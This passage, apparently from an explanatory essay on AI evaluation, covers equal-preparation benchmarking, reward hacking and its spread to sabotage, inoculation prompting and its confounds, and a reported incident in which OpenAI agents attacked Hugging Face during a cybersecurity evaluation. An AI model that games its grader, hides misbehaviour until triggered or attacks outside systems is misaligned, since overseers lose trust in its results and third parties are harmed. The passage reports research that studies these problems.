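Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this remedy by training all the models they compared on the same material before testing them. Newer models had outperformed older ones trained with similar amounts of computation, but most of that lead disappeared after the shared training. This training served the same purpose as explaining the two-step task to patients and healthy volunteers. They also found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models showed up in smaller ones after training.

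Ranking models after equal preparation is much fairer than ranking them after whatever preparation each developer chose. The remedy is imperfect because practice questions teach some of the subject as well as the format.

### The same cheating under two instructions

In these experiments, the instruction mostly affected how much of its ability a model showed. An instruction can also affect what a model learns from a reward. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward by exploiting the grader, for instance by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack in training also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, which included sabotaging work.

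The remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt told the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit the grader, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other situations.

A likely explanation is that the model can learn more than one lesson from the same reward, as it could when the coin was always at the end of the level. If the instruction asks for an honest solution, rewarding a hack also rewards disobedience, and the model may learn to disobey whenever doing so earns a reward. If the instruction permits the hack, the model earns the same reward without disobeying.

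*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms the effect. Models trained with such prompts showed about as little bad behaviour elsewhere as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also tried to create the same attitude in advance by training a model on documents in which reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. This model defended that view when questioned, even in debate, but the bad behaviour still spread when it learned to hack. Apparently a general belief isn't enough, and the permission may have to be in the prompt when the model is rewarded.

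Inoculation prompting may also seem to work because the model has learned to misbehave only when it sees something like the special prompt, which is present in training but absent in the test. Riché and nielsrolf raised this objection in February 2026, in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. One control would be to train with an irrelevant sentence in place of the permission. If that worked equally well, the meaning of the instruction would matter less than the change of prompt.

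A model that has been given its task may also try to find out how it will be scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents. Its August report concluded that they seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand the evaluation's scorer, according to the summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.
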